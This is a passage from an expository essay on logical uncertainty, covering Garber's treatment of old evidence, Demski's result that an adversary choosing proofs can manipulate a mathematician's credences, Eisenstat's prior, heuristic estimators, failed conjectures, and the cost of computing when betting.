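Garber proves that at least one assignment of credences satisfies the rule in step 4 and still gives every such implication a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except an implication from a logical truth to a contradiction. He also works through an example in which e is certain and the reasoner has the following credences.

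| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The credence in h starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the reasoner learns that h implies e, only the left column remains, and the credence in h rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, although the reasoner was certain of e throughout.

The increase depends on the numbers in the table. Someone with credences of 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row also starts at 0.4 for both h and the implication, and also obeys every rule of the system. But the same discovery lowers their credence in h to 0.25. Garber proves that, outside some trivial cases, infinitely many assignments give an increase. He leaves historians to establish whether Einstein and others had such credences. His system therefore allows the right answer about Mercury but doesn't derive it from a general rule.

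Glymour, who had seen an early version of this proposal, agreed that the discovery of a logical connection is what matters. But he thought the interesting question was which connections make evidence relevant to a theory, and that degrees of belief do little to answer it. This seems right as a criticism of the table, where the result depends entirely on the reasoner already expecting true theories to imply e more often than false ones.

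Philosophers have since tried to extend Garber's idea to theories that explain old evidence without strictly implying it. Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson made one such attempt in 2015, and Jan Sprenger made another the same year. Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, concludes that these attempts are either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation involved. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, instead appeals to *fragmentation*, the idea that people keep their beliefs in separate compartments and don't consult all of them at once.

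### What Garber's reasoner still has to know

Gaifman, like Eells, objects that Garber's reasoner remains omniscient about truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

Garber anticipates this and replies that such knowledge falls far short of omniscience. The implications that interest scientists usually depend on mathematics and on the words "all" and "some", and the reasoner doesn't have to recognize implications of that kind. He also distinguishes being certain that a sentence is true from being certain that logic guarantees it. His reasoner must be certain of "A or not A" but may doubt the separate sentence "'A or not A' is a logical truth". Anyone who finds this odd can add a rule that removes the doubt without affecting the cases he cares about.

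But truth-functional logic can be very hard. For example, N = 2^400 − 593 is a 121-digit number. If each binary digit of two unknown numbers p and q has its own atomic sentence, "this digit is a 1", then "and", "or" and "not" are enough to write a long sentence meaning "p and q are both greater than 1, and their product is N". If N is prime, this sentence is false whatever the digits are, and Garber's reasoner must give it a credence of 0 without running any test. A reasoner can avoid this by leaving the digits out of the problem, but then the theory depends on the choice of sentences as much as Gaifman's local algebra does.

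Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane use a die to argue that Garber's method changes the claim a person was unsure of. In a similar example, someone rolls a die, calls the result n, and offers a bet that n³ − n is a multiple of 6. The six possible values are 0, 6, 24, 60, 120 and 210, so the bet wins whichever face comes up. A person who hasn't worked this out might have a credence of 0.8 that it wins.

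Standard probability theory treats a claim about the roll as the set of faces that make it true. Here that set contains all six faces, so the claim has probability 1. Garber's method adds an atomic sentence, "every face gives a multiple of 6", which can be true or false alongside each face. This makes twelve cases instead of six, and the person can give the new sentence a credence of 0.8. However, nothing in the twelve cases connects the sentence with cubes or multiples of 6, so the person has a credence in an unanalysed sentence rather than in the fact about n³ − n that they were unsure of.

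Garber would answer that the meaning comes from outside the system. People use it when they set their initial credences and again when they check whether the sentence is true, just as they do with a sentence about Mercury. Somebody could use the system this way, but they would have to do all the arithmetic themselves. They could work out the six values, write them down, and keep a credence of 0.8 in the new sentence without violating any rule of the system.

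### Proofs chosen by an adversary

Learning that a theory implies a known fact can raise one's credence in it, but learning that it implies a doubtful claim usually lowers it. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses the axiom of choice as a real-life example. The axiom implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, according to which one can divide a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe may reasonably become less confident in the axiom.

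The same reasoning makes a mathematician open to manipulation. Suppose the mathematician has a credence of 1/2 in each of the unsettled claims A, B₁, B₂ and so on, and treats them all as independent. The four combinations of truth values for A and B₁ are then equally likely. A proof that A implies B₁ rules out the combination in which A is true and B₁ is false. A is true in one of the three that remain, so its credence falls to 1/3 and its odds halve from 1:1 to 1:2.

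A proof that A implies B₂ halves the odds again, which lowers the credence to 1/5. After ten such proofs the odds are 1 to 1,024 and the credence is 1/1025. The adversary can then raise the credence by proving that not-A implies other unsettled claims, C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which also had an independent credence of 1/2. Each proof doubles the odds of A, so ten of them restore the credence to 1/2 and ten more raise it to 1024/1025. The adversary can repeat this as often as they like without stating anything false.

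An adversary needs a supply of suitable claims, and Demski shows that one always exists. The simplest version of the result, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes these assumptions:

- A program can compute the mathematician's credences.
- The credences obey the probability axioms as far as truth-functional logic is concerned.
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic has a credence of 0.
- The mathematician conditions on each theorem they see, and on nothing else.

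Under these assumptions, if A has a credence strictly between 0 and 1, an adversary can choose theorems that drive it as low or as high as they want. The argument for lowering it goes as follows:

1. No program can answer every question of the form "is this sentence a theorem?" with yes for all theorems and no for all sentences that the axioms refute. This is a known limit on computation, and it holds even if the program may answer as it likes about sentences that the axioms leave open.
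2. If every theorem had a credence above 1/2 given A, every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. Checking which side of 1/2 a credence falls on would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which step 1 rules out. So some theorem T has a credence of at most 1/2 given A.
3. Since T is a theorem, so is "A implies T". The adversary shows the mathematician this second theorem without mentioning that T is one.
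4. Conditioning on "A implies T" removes the cases where A is true and T is false, which make up at least half of the credence in A. It removes none of the cases where A is false. The odds of A therefore fall by at least half.

The adversary can then look for another theorem that is doubtful given A and repeat the process. Demski proves a related result for a mathematician who trusts proofs and conditions on "T is provable" instead of on T. Conditioning on provability protects some sentences, but for others an adversary can make the credence swing forever, getting arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

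The trick depends on the adversary holding back some proofs. In the example with ten claims, if the adversary then proves B₁ to B₁₀, the implications from A add no information, and the credence in A returns to exactly 1/2. A mathematician who read the proof of "A implies T" might also notice that it never uses A and proves T on its own. The theorem covers reasoners who update only on the sentence proved, so it counts less against people who read proofs than against programs that receive a list of theorems.

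Demski worries less about hostile mathematicians than about people who mislead themselves. A person who spends a month deriving doubtful consequences of a conjecture, and never tries to derive any from its negation, will end up with a low credence in the conjecture. Much of that doubt would come from the order in which they looked for proofs. The same can happen with claims that somebody later proves or refutes, so a bettor could lose money on them in the meantime.

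Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the mathematician's mistake is to ignore where the information comes from. If a person shows you only red balls from a pit of mixed balls, you should not conclude that most of the balls are red. Similarly, a mathematician who expects to see more proofs against A should hardly react to another one. Demski could not find a good way to model this. In a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), he argues that manipulation is fairly easy, which blocks some possible ways around the result. The adversary can succeed even with theorems that reduce the odds only slightly. If each B has a credence of 0.9 instead of 0.5, each proof cuts the odds of A by only a tenth, but 66 proofs still push the credence below one in a thousand.

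### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents Sam Eisenstat's way to limit the movement without giving up conditioning. The reasoner imagines drawing true sentences one at a time from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive weight. If a draw contradicts the sentences already kept by truth-functional logic alone, the reasoner imagines discarding it and drawing again. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it appears somewhere in the endless sequence of kept sentences.

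Demski had already proposed a prior much like this one. Eisenstat added the idea of treating proofs as the announcements. When the reasoner sees T proved as the fifth theorem, they condition on "the fifth announcement is T", which is more specific than "T is true". The trolling theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the reasoner conditions on T or on its provability.

As long as the announcements have not settled A, the chance that A is announced next is at least μ(A), since discarding other sentences can only increase it. The credence in A can therefore never fall below μ(A), and for the same reason it can never rise above 1 − μ(not A). If μ(A) and μ(not A) are both 0.01, no sequence of proofs can move the credence in an unsettled A outside the range from 0.01 to 0.99.

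A small example shows how this weakens the adversary. Suppose A and not-A each have a weight of 0.01, the claims B₁ to B₁₀ and their negations each have a weight of 0.001, and no other sentence bears on these. The credence in A starts at 1/2. After proofs that A implies each of the ten claims, nature can refute A by announcing not-A or the negation of any B. These eleven sentences have a total weight of 0.02, against 0.01 for A itself, so A comes first about a third of the time. The credence in A falls to 0.337, slightly more than a third because nature may announce some of the B's and so rule out their negations. Under the earlier assumptions, the same ten proofs reduced it to 1/1025. More proofs would lower it further, but the weights can't sum to more than 1, so the adversary eventually has to use claims with too little weight to matter.

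Demski also proves that the credences converge whatever the order of the proofs, and that their final values depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces. If those sentences include every logical truth, the final credences are fully coherent.

The protection is slight for most sentences. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, points out that the weights must add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. Fewer than 1,000 can have a weight above 0.001, and an adversary could still swing the reasoner's credences in all the others between 0.001 and 0.999. The reasoner can choose which sentences to protect, but only in advance, and it can't protect all the claims in an infinite family equally.

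Eisenstat's reasoner also never realises that somebody is choosing the proofs. After a thousand theorems that all count against A, they still expect the next announcement to be a random draw from μ. They have to check each draw against everything already announced, which may be as hard as the truth-functional problems that Garber's reasoner must solve. And they have no general way to learn from frequencies, because a theorem changes their credence in another sentence only through truth-functional connections. Even after seeing a million digits of pi, a tenth of them 7s, they need not have a credence close to 0.1 that the next digit is a 7.

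## Credence in general conjectures

A reasoner with sensible credences about single digits of pi still needs a way to assign credences to claims about infinitely many digits. In a 1951 lecture, the logician Kurt Gödel gave an example: for each n, at least one digit between the n-th and the n²-th decimal of pi is not 0. He thought the probability of this claim "converges toward 1" as one verifies it for greater and greater n. MacFie quotes the passage and notes that the philosopher George Boolos asked for which n the probability would exceed 0.999.

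### An answer for Boolos

Let G be the claim that this holds for every n from 2 on. (For n = 1 there are no digits in between.) The n-th and the n²-th decimals have n² − n − 1 digits between them. Suppose someone treats the digits as independent and gives each a credence of 1/10 of being 0. Their credence that a whole block consists of 0s shrinks very fast:

| n | Digits in between | Credence that all are 0 |
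|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 5 | 10^−5 |
| 4 | 11 | 10^−11 |
| 5 | 19 | 10^−19 |

The sum of these credences is the expected number of failures, and the credence in at least one failure can't be larger than that. This holds even though the blocks overlap, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent. From n = 3 on, the sum is barely more than 10^−5.

Before looking at any digits, this person should therefore have a credence of about 0.9 in G. Nearly all their doubt concerns n = 2, which is the answer to Boolos. Pi begins 3.1415, so the only digit between the second and fourth decimals is a 1. Once they have read that digit, their credence in G rises to about 0.99999.

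Boolos imagined that the claim had not failed below n = 1,000,000. Checking that far reduces the expected number of failures from 10^−5 to about 10^−1,000,000,000,000, which makes no practical difference to a bettor.

Someone with no model of the digits might start with a credence of 1/2 that the claim never fails, and spread the other 1/2 evenly over every constant failure rate from 0 to 1. After k successes their odds on G are k + 1 to 1, so they pass 0.999 only after checking every n up to 1,000. Another reasoner without a model might spread all their credence evenly over the failure rates, with no extra weight on a rate of exactly 0. They never pass 0.999, because after k successes their credence that the next m cases also succeed is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1), which falls to 0 as m grows. The reasoner with a model sees the same cases but passes 0.999 by n = 2. Both reasoners without a model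 wrongly assume that every case has the same chance of failure, although the later blocks are far longer.

A careful bettor would also allow for mistakes in the model. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 100 chance that pi has some structure nobody has noticed, and a 1 in 20 chance that such a structure would make G false. This lowers their credence by 0.0005, fifty times as much as the 10^−5 for bad luck. Even a proof that pi is normal would not remove the doubt entirely. G could still fail for a few values of n, though not for infinitely many, because each failure means that almost all of the first n² digits are 0s.

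In this case, a proof settles the matter. In 1953 Kurt Mahler showed that a fraction with denominator q, for any q above 1, differs from pi by more than 1/q^42. Suppose that all the digits between the n-th and the n²-th were 0. Cutting pi off after n decimals would then give a fraction with denominator 10^n that differs from pi by at most 10^−(n² − 1). Mahler's theorem rules this out for n = 43 and above, and checking the first 43 decimals rules out the smaller values. So G is true. MacFie warns that a bet on G has no defined outcome if neither a proof nor a refutation exists, but since a proof exists, the bet pays out.

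### The presumption of independence

Multiplying the digits' credences together relies on the *presumption of independence*, a term from Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Someone who has estimates of P(A) and P(B), and knows nothing about how A and B are related, should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B) until they notice a connection. Christiano and colleagues say the idea is not new and credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially this form.

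Their first example is the twin prime conjecture, which remains open despite Zhang's theorem about wider gaps. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, each with the usual probability of about 1/ln x, then both are true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over all x up to a million gives about 6,250 expected pairs, and the sum grows without limit. If the pairs are also independent of each other, there are infinitely many with probability 1.

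There are connections to correct for. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The prime 3 works the other way. Independence implies that neither number is a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases, but the true share is 1/3, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. The same calculation for every prime gives

2 × 3/4 × 15/16 × 35/36 × … ≈ 1.32,

which raises the estimate to about 8,250. The actual number of pairs below a million is 8,169.

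Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. There may be unusually few pairs by chance, or someone may find a new connection that changes the estimate completely. The probability accounts only for the first. For example, the uncorrected argument also predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

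Fermat's last theorem shows both small and large revisions. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues treat "is a sum of two fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as independent and get a 2.8% chance of a solution. They then revise this figure several times:

- The smallest case that contributes anything has 6 as the larger number on the left. Checking it turns up no solution, which lowers the chance to 2.3%.
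- Multiplying a solution through by a constant gives another solution, so only cases without a common factor need counting. This lowers the chance to 1.4%.
- Fourth powers and sums of fourth powers both cluster towards the lower end of each range, which raises it to 1.7%.
- Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

Checking more cases soon makes a solution very unlikely, because almost all of the 2.8% came from small numbers.

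For n = 3, the same method predicts a solution with probability 1, and about three solutions among numbers up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic formula that turns any solution into a larger one. With more work, one can show that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

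When an argument of this kind gives a conjecture a probability of 1, a bettor's credence should still be lower, because somebody may find another formula like the one for cubes.

### Further Fermat primes

Pierre de Fermat believed that every number Fₙ = 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides the sixth, F₅ = 4,294,967,297. Nobody has found another prime in the sequence. Boklan and Conway (2016) report in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!* that F₅ through F₃₂ are all composite, so any further prime must be F₃₃ or later.

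A first estimate uses only the size of the Fermat numbers Fₙ. G. H. Hardy and E. M. Wright take this approach in their textbook, and *Primes Generated by Recurrence Sequences* later does the same. Since ln Fₙ is about 0.693 × 2^n, the chance that Fₙ is prime is about 1.44/2^n. Adding these chances from n = 33 on gives 3.4 × 10^−10 expected primes.

But small primes cannot divide these numbers. Euler and Édouard Lucas proved that for n above 1, every prime divisor of Fₙ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 2^(n+2), and so is larger than 2^(n+2). For F₃₃ this excludes all primes below about 34 billion. The correction used for 2^400 − 593 applies here too. By Mertens's theorem, the correction factors for all primes up to 2^(n+2) multiply to about 1.23 × (n + 2), which is 43 for F₃₃. This raises the expected number of further Fermat primes to 1.5 × 10^−8, or one in 67 million.

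The connection found by Euler and Lucas also restricts the larger primes, and only about one in 2^(n+1) of them leaves the required remainder. But Boklan and Conway cite evidence that the permitted primes divide Fermat numbers far more often than they divide ordinary numbers of the same size. If we treat 2 as typical of the numbers whose remainders meet the same conditions, the increase is also about 2^(n+1)-fold. The two effects then cancel, leaving the estimate at 1.5 × 10^−8.

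Boklan and Conway get a lower figure. They divide the number of primes near Fₙ that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 2^(2n) by the number of all integers near Fₙ whose prime divisors have the permitted form. This gives a probability of at most 4/2^n for each Fₙ, and less than a billionth in total. However, Fₙ always leaves that remainder, so ordinary conditioning would apply the restriction to both counts. Each Fermat number would then have at least about an even chance of being prime, which is hard to believe after 28 composites in a row. Most numbers of this size with only permitted divisors are prime, but Fₙ is not typical of them, because the permitted primes are more likely to divide it. The larger estimate therefore seems better founded, though the difference would hardly matter for betting.

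In Fermat's day, the corrected formula would have predicted about 0.9 further Fermat primes after the first five. The 28 composites found since then have reduced that to 1.5 × 10^−8, because each check removes its own term from the sum and the early terms make up almost all of it. This reduction doesn't depend on using the composites as a sample to predict the remaining cases.

### Attempts to make the rule exact

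People who use the presumption of independence rely on judgment about which connections matter. Christiano and colleagues would like to replace this judgment with a program, which they call a *heuristic estimator*. It would take a claim and any set of arguments about it and always return a best estimate, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict on a claim unless the proposed proof is valid.

They list six properties an estimator should have. Its estimates for constants and sums should behave like averages, it should be consistent with proofs, and it should multiply estimates where no argument connects two quantities. Its output should not change when irrelevant arguments are added or when relevant ones are repeated or rearranged. They know of no estimator with all six properties. The simplest candidate treats every step of a calculation as independent. In their example, a small logical circuit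 outputs 1 for a quarter of its inputs, but this candidate estimates 30/64 because it does not account for an input that two parts of the circuit share. Their best attempt can track such connections, but it sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some kind of claim would be too low, it should already have raised them.

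More recent work examines whether there is always a connection to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of pi's digits were 3s, there should be an explanation, even if nobody could prove it. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can always be undone.

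A circuit that scrambles 3n bits has 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs for these inputs were random, each would end in n zeros with probability 2^−n, so the expected number of such outputs would be 2^n. The chance of getting none would be about e^(−2^n), which for n = 10 is about 10^−445. Some circuits nevertheless produce none, such as the one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that there is a fast program that accepts some reasonably short piece of advice about every such circuit, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. The advice would serve as the explanation. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the Center thinks that if it is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms.

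The Center is mainly interested in neural networks, and hopes to predict their rare outputs without running them enormous numbers of times. Its *Competing with sampling*, also from 2025, gives an example of two ways to use checked cases. Suppose an argument suggests that a function of n bits has an average output of 0, and somebody then computes it for a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. An estimator that only adds up contributions supported by reasons should now answer 100/2^n, because there is no reason to think the other inputs resemble those hundred. An estimator that treats the hundred as a sample should answer 1.

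A later essay, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, reports that this line of work has produced many concrete technical problems. The example does not settle how far someone pricing a bet on a conjecture should treat the checked cases as a sample.

### Conjectures that failed late

Inferring a general claim from its instances is called *enumerative induction*, and in mathematics it has some spectacular failures. In 1769 Euler conjectured that three fourth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to a fourth power. Noam Elkies refuted this in 1988, and the smallest counterexample is

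95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Someone who had tried all the smaller numbers would have found no exception, but the presumption of independence gives the right answer. Christiano and colleagues note that it predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly.

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every x from 2 on, at least half of the whole numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors and 10 = 2 × 5 has two. The conjecture first fails at x = 906,150,257. Someone who started with an even chance that it never fails, and spread the rest of their credence evenly over constant failure rates, would have offered odds of more than 900 million to 1 on it after checking every smaller x.

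If each number were labelled odd or even by the toss of a fair coin, the lead would change hands infinitely often with probability 1, so the conjecture would fail. But it would probably have failed much sooner, since "even" would have only about 1 chance in 38,000 of never taking the lead in so many tosses. The long run of successes was therefore good evidence against the fair-coin model, but much weaker evidence for the conjecture, because a bias could also explain the run.

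Such a bias exists. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the lead of "odd" over "even" has a steady part of about 0.68√x, plus fluctuations that depend on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which also govern how the primes are distributed. The fluctuations also grow at least as fast as √x, so the steady part never outgrows them. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture would require the zeros to satisfy special numerical relations, which nobody had reason to expect. A mathematician who knew of his result should have doubted the conjecture sixteen years before Brian Haselgrove disproved it, regardless of the tables of checked cases.

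The same pattern appears when the number of primes up to x is compared with the *logarithmic integral* li(x), which adds up the density 1/ln t from 0 to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while li(1,000,000) is about 78,628. The prime count is lower at every x anyone has checked, and computations have ruled out an exception below 10^19. Yet J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the prime count overtakes li(x) infinitely often. Nobody knows where this first happens, but it is before 1.4 × 10^316.

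The simplest random model includes each number t in a set with probability 1/ln t, independently of the others. The size of this set would fluctuate around li(x) and exceed it about half the time, so the model correctly predicts that the inequality fails but overestimates how often. The model leaves out Bernhard Riemann's finding that li(x) actually estimates the number of primes plus half the number of squares of primes, a third of the number of cubes of primes, and so on. There are 168 primes below 1,000, so the squares alone account for 84 of the 130 by which li(x) exceeds the number of primes below a million.

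With this correction, a random model also predicts the frequency correctly. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak assumed the Riemann hypothesis and presumed that the zeros are independent, meaning that they satisfy no special numerical relations. They calculated that the prime count is ahead for about 0.00000026 of all numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale. If exceptions are that rare, we should expect to find none up to 10^19, and a check of every number in that range found none.

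Squares of primes also explain a bias that Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 usually outnumber those that leave 1. The squares of odd primes all leave 1, and the two counts balance when these squares are included. Christiano and colleagues believe that nobody recognised this argument until many decades after Chebyshev's observation, which suggests that a bettor may have to wait decades for someone to find a connection like this.

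Gödel's claim and Pólya's conjecture both have long records of success, so we can't distinguish them by counting successes. For Gödel's claim, the chance of failure shrinks so quickly that its sum over all the remaining cases is negligible, whereas for Pólya's conjecture it shrinks too slowly for that sum to stay small.

Instances are much stronger evidence for a conjecture when one counterexample would imply many others. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. A small map that needed five colours could be part of countless larger maps, which would then need five colours too. MacFie mentions results showing that, if there were any counterexamples, nearly every sufficiently large map would be one. Before the theorem was proved, four-colouring a single large map picked at random would therefore have been strong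 evidence for it.

Support can also come from a broader conjecture. In a comment on Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan, who recalled that experts had no common view on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes, until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture then persuaded them that both were true, although it had no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture. A coherent reasoner must be at least as confident in the Poincaré conjecture as in the broader one, which implies it, although Morgan calls the effect on the experts paradoxical.

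### Gaifman inductivity and non-dogmatism

Even if instances are poor evidence for a general claim in the short run, one might expect them to be convincing eventually. *Gaifman inductivity* requires that credence in a true universal claim approach 1 as the reasoner checks all its instances. It doesn't specify how quickly, so it allows a reasoner's credence to barely rise after 900 million successes.

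The name comes from a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964. In a form equivalent to the one in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026), the condition is that the probability that every number has a property equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. Suppose a coherent reasoner who satisfies this condition gives the universal claim a credence of 0.2. Their credence that the first n cases all hold then falls towards 0.2 as n grows. When they learn that those cases do hold, conditioning divides 0.2 by their earlier credence in those cases, so their credence in the universal claim approaches 1 as n grows.

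Conditioning can never raise a credence that starts at 0. Gaifman's condition therefore has to be combined with *non-dogmatism*, the rule that a reasoner never gives a sentence a credence of 0 without having refuted it. Many methods of assigning credences to mathematical sentences satisfy this rule, but Christiano and colleagues ask whether it is a fundamental principle. A reasoner might forever keep a little credence that the twin prime conjecture is false, in case a reason for its failure turns up, even if no such reason exists.

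Taken literally, non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity conflict in the long run. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, its axioms cannot refute the claim that they are inconsistent, so non-dogmatism requires nonzero credence in that claim. But "no number encodes a proof of a contradiction" is then a true universal claim, and a simple computation can verify each instance. Gaifman inductivity therefore requires the credence in it to approach 1, so the credence in inconsistency must approach 0. A weaker version of non-dogmatism avoids the conflict by requiring only that the credence in a true sentence not approach 0.

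Even the weaker version is out of reach for a program. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the result at a workshop in 2013, and MIRI released their report the following year. It distinguishes two kinds of sentence:

- A *Π₁ sentence* says that every number passes a test that a program can carry out. Gödel's claim, Pólya's conjecture and "there are no further Fermat primes" are examples.
- A *Π₂ sentence* says that for every number there is another such that the two together pass a test. The twin prime conjecture is an example, since it says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

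Sawin and Demski show that if a computable method's credences approach 1 for every true Π₁ sentence and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, then its final credences in some short, true Π₂ sentences are arbitrarily low.

One way to see why is to write a program that consults the reasoner's own credences. Assume that the credences settle down over time and that their final values are coherent. Let T be the sentence "this program halts on every input", which is Π₂ because it says that for every input there is a step at which the program stops. Given an input k, the program computes the reasoner's credence in T at stage k, stage k + 1 and so on, and halts as soon as it finds one below 1/k. (Programmers have standard techniques for writing a program that refers to itself.)

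1. Suppose T is false. Then on some input k the program runs forever, so from stage k on the credence in T never falls below 1/k.
2. In that case "the program runs forever on input k" is a true Π₁ sentence, since for any number of steps one can check that it has not yet halted. Gaifman inductivity takes the credence in this sentence to 1.
3. The sentence contradicts T, so coherence takes the credence in T to 0. This is impossible if it never falls below 1/k. So T is true.
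4. Since T is true, the program halts on every input. For every k, then, the credence in T is below 1/k at stage k or some later stage. As the credences settle down, they can only settle at 0.

The reasoner ends up with a credence of 0 in a true sentence, so it violates even the weaker form of non-dogmatism. The argument uses five assumptions, and dropping any one of them avoids this conclusion.

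If we drop the assumption that a program computes the credences, some probabilities satisfy both Gaifman's condition and a form of non-dogmatism named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, as Marcus Hutter and colleagues prove in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). But bounded reasoners could not use them. Mercier and colleagues examine a related framework, published by Gaifman and Marc Snir in 1982, in which every truth of arithmetic has probability 1 and every falsehood 0. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula can do. So no program can compute them, or even approach them in stages.

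Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty and required a definition only for the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, which determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetical sentences, which were the reason for using a rich language. Their proposal replaces truth in the standard numbers with provability and drops Gaifman's condition. Formulas of arithmetic can then define the probabilities, but programs still cannot compute them.

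Without coherence, a reasoner could be almost certain that a program runs forever on input 5 and still give a credence of 0.5 to its halting on every input. A bookmaker could profit by betting against these credences without knowing anything about the program, as with the person who paid $1.30 for two bets of which only one could win. If the credences are coherent but need not settle down, the credence in T can keep falling towards 0 and recovering, so that the reasoner never forms a final opinion.

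That leaves a choice between non-dogmatism and Gaifman inductivity. A reasoner without non-dogmatism will eventually offer arbitrarily long odds against some true Π₂ sentence. A reasoner without Gaifman inductivity may check every instance of a true universal claim and stay at a credence of 0.9 forever. The second fault seems easier to accept. The reasoner can still become certain of each instance as it checks it, and it can still approach certainty about a general claim when it has an argument, such as the one about blocks of digits, that failures become rare fast enough. It loses only the guarantee that checking instances will bring it close to certainty without such an argument. Instances alone can mislead, since Pólya's conjecture is false even though its first 906,150,255 instances are true.

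## Betting on a computation and deciding when to stop computing

Checking more instances of a conjecture, testing more bases, or computing more digits takes time, so a bettor has to decide when to stop. Savage's remark about risking money on a remote digit of pi concerns this decision.

Suppose someone offers a prize V for naming the digit and charges nothing for a wrong answer. A reasoner with a credence of 0.1 in each digit can name any of them, and the guess is worth 0.1V. Computing the digit first makes the prize certain but costs c, so it is worth V − c. Computing is better when V − c is greater than 0.1V, or equivalently when c is less than 0.9V. If the prize is $10, the guess is worth $1 and the reasoner should be willing to spend up to $9 on the computation.

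If the prize is for correctly saying whether the digit is odd or even, a guess is worth 0.5V and computing is worthwhile only when it costs less than 0.5V, or $5. In general, a reasoner should pay no more for the answer than the prize multiplied by the chance that their best guess is wrong. For example, after 2^400 − 593 has passed ten rounds of Rabin's test, the chance that it is composite is at most about one in 17,000. A proof that it is prime would add less than a tenth of a cent to the value of a $10 bet.

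A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit of pi in about a second, so anyone with a laptop should compute it for almost any prize. Computing the 310 trillionth digit took a server more than three months. If someone is offered $10 to name that digit and can't look it up, they should guess, even though they have a 90% chance of being wrong.

### Why coherence cannot express the choice

A coherent reasoner has credence 1 in the correct digit. Naming the digit without computing it is therefore worth V to them, and computing it first is worth V − c, so they never gain by computing. Savage concluded that the theory requires the person to compute the digit. Both conclusions are correct, though they sound like opposites, because the axioms require the right answer but give no value to computation, which is the only way a bounded reasoner could find it.

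Standard game theory has the same gap, because it treats computation as free. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, begins with a game in which a player receives a random odd n-bit number and must either say whether it is prime or play safe. In the standard theory, the only equilibrium is to work out the answer, however large n is. Halpern and Pass think that most people would eventually play safe, once computing the answer costs more than the dollar they stand to gain by giving it.

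Suppose someone is asked whether a random odd number of 400 binary digits is prime. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. About one in 139 such numbers is prime, so someone who always answers "composite" is right 138 times out of 139 but loses $5.21 per answer on average. Passing is better than guessing, and computing the answer for certain is better than passing only if the computation costs less than $1.

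A player can also run ten rounds of Rabin's test, answer "composite" if any base is a witness, and answer "prime" otherwise. This program never gets a prime wrong, and its chance of getting a given composite wrong is at most about one in a million. Before subtracting the cost of the test, the program is worth $2 to within about a tenth of a cent. So the best program for this game is one that can make mistakes. Halpern and Pass make a similar point in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), that a randomized test may be fast enough when every deterministic one is too slow.

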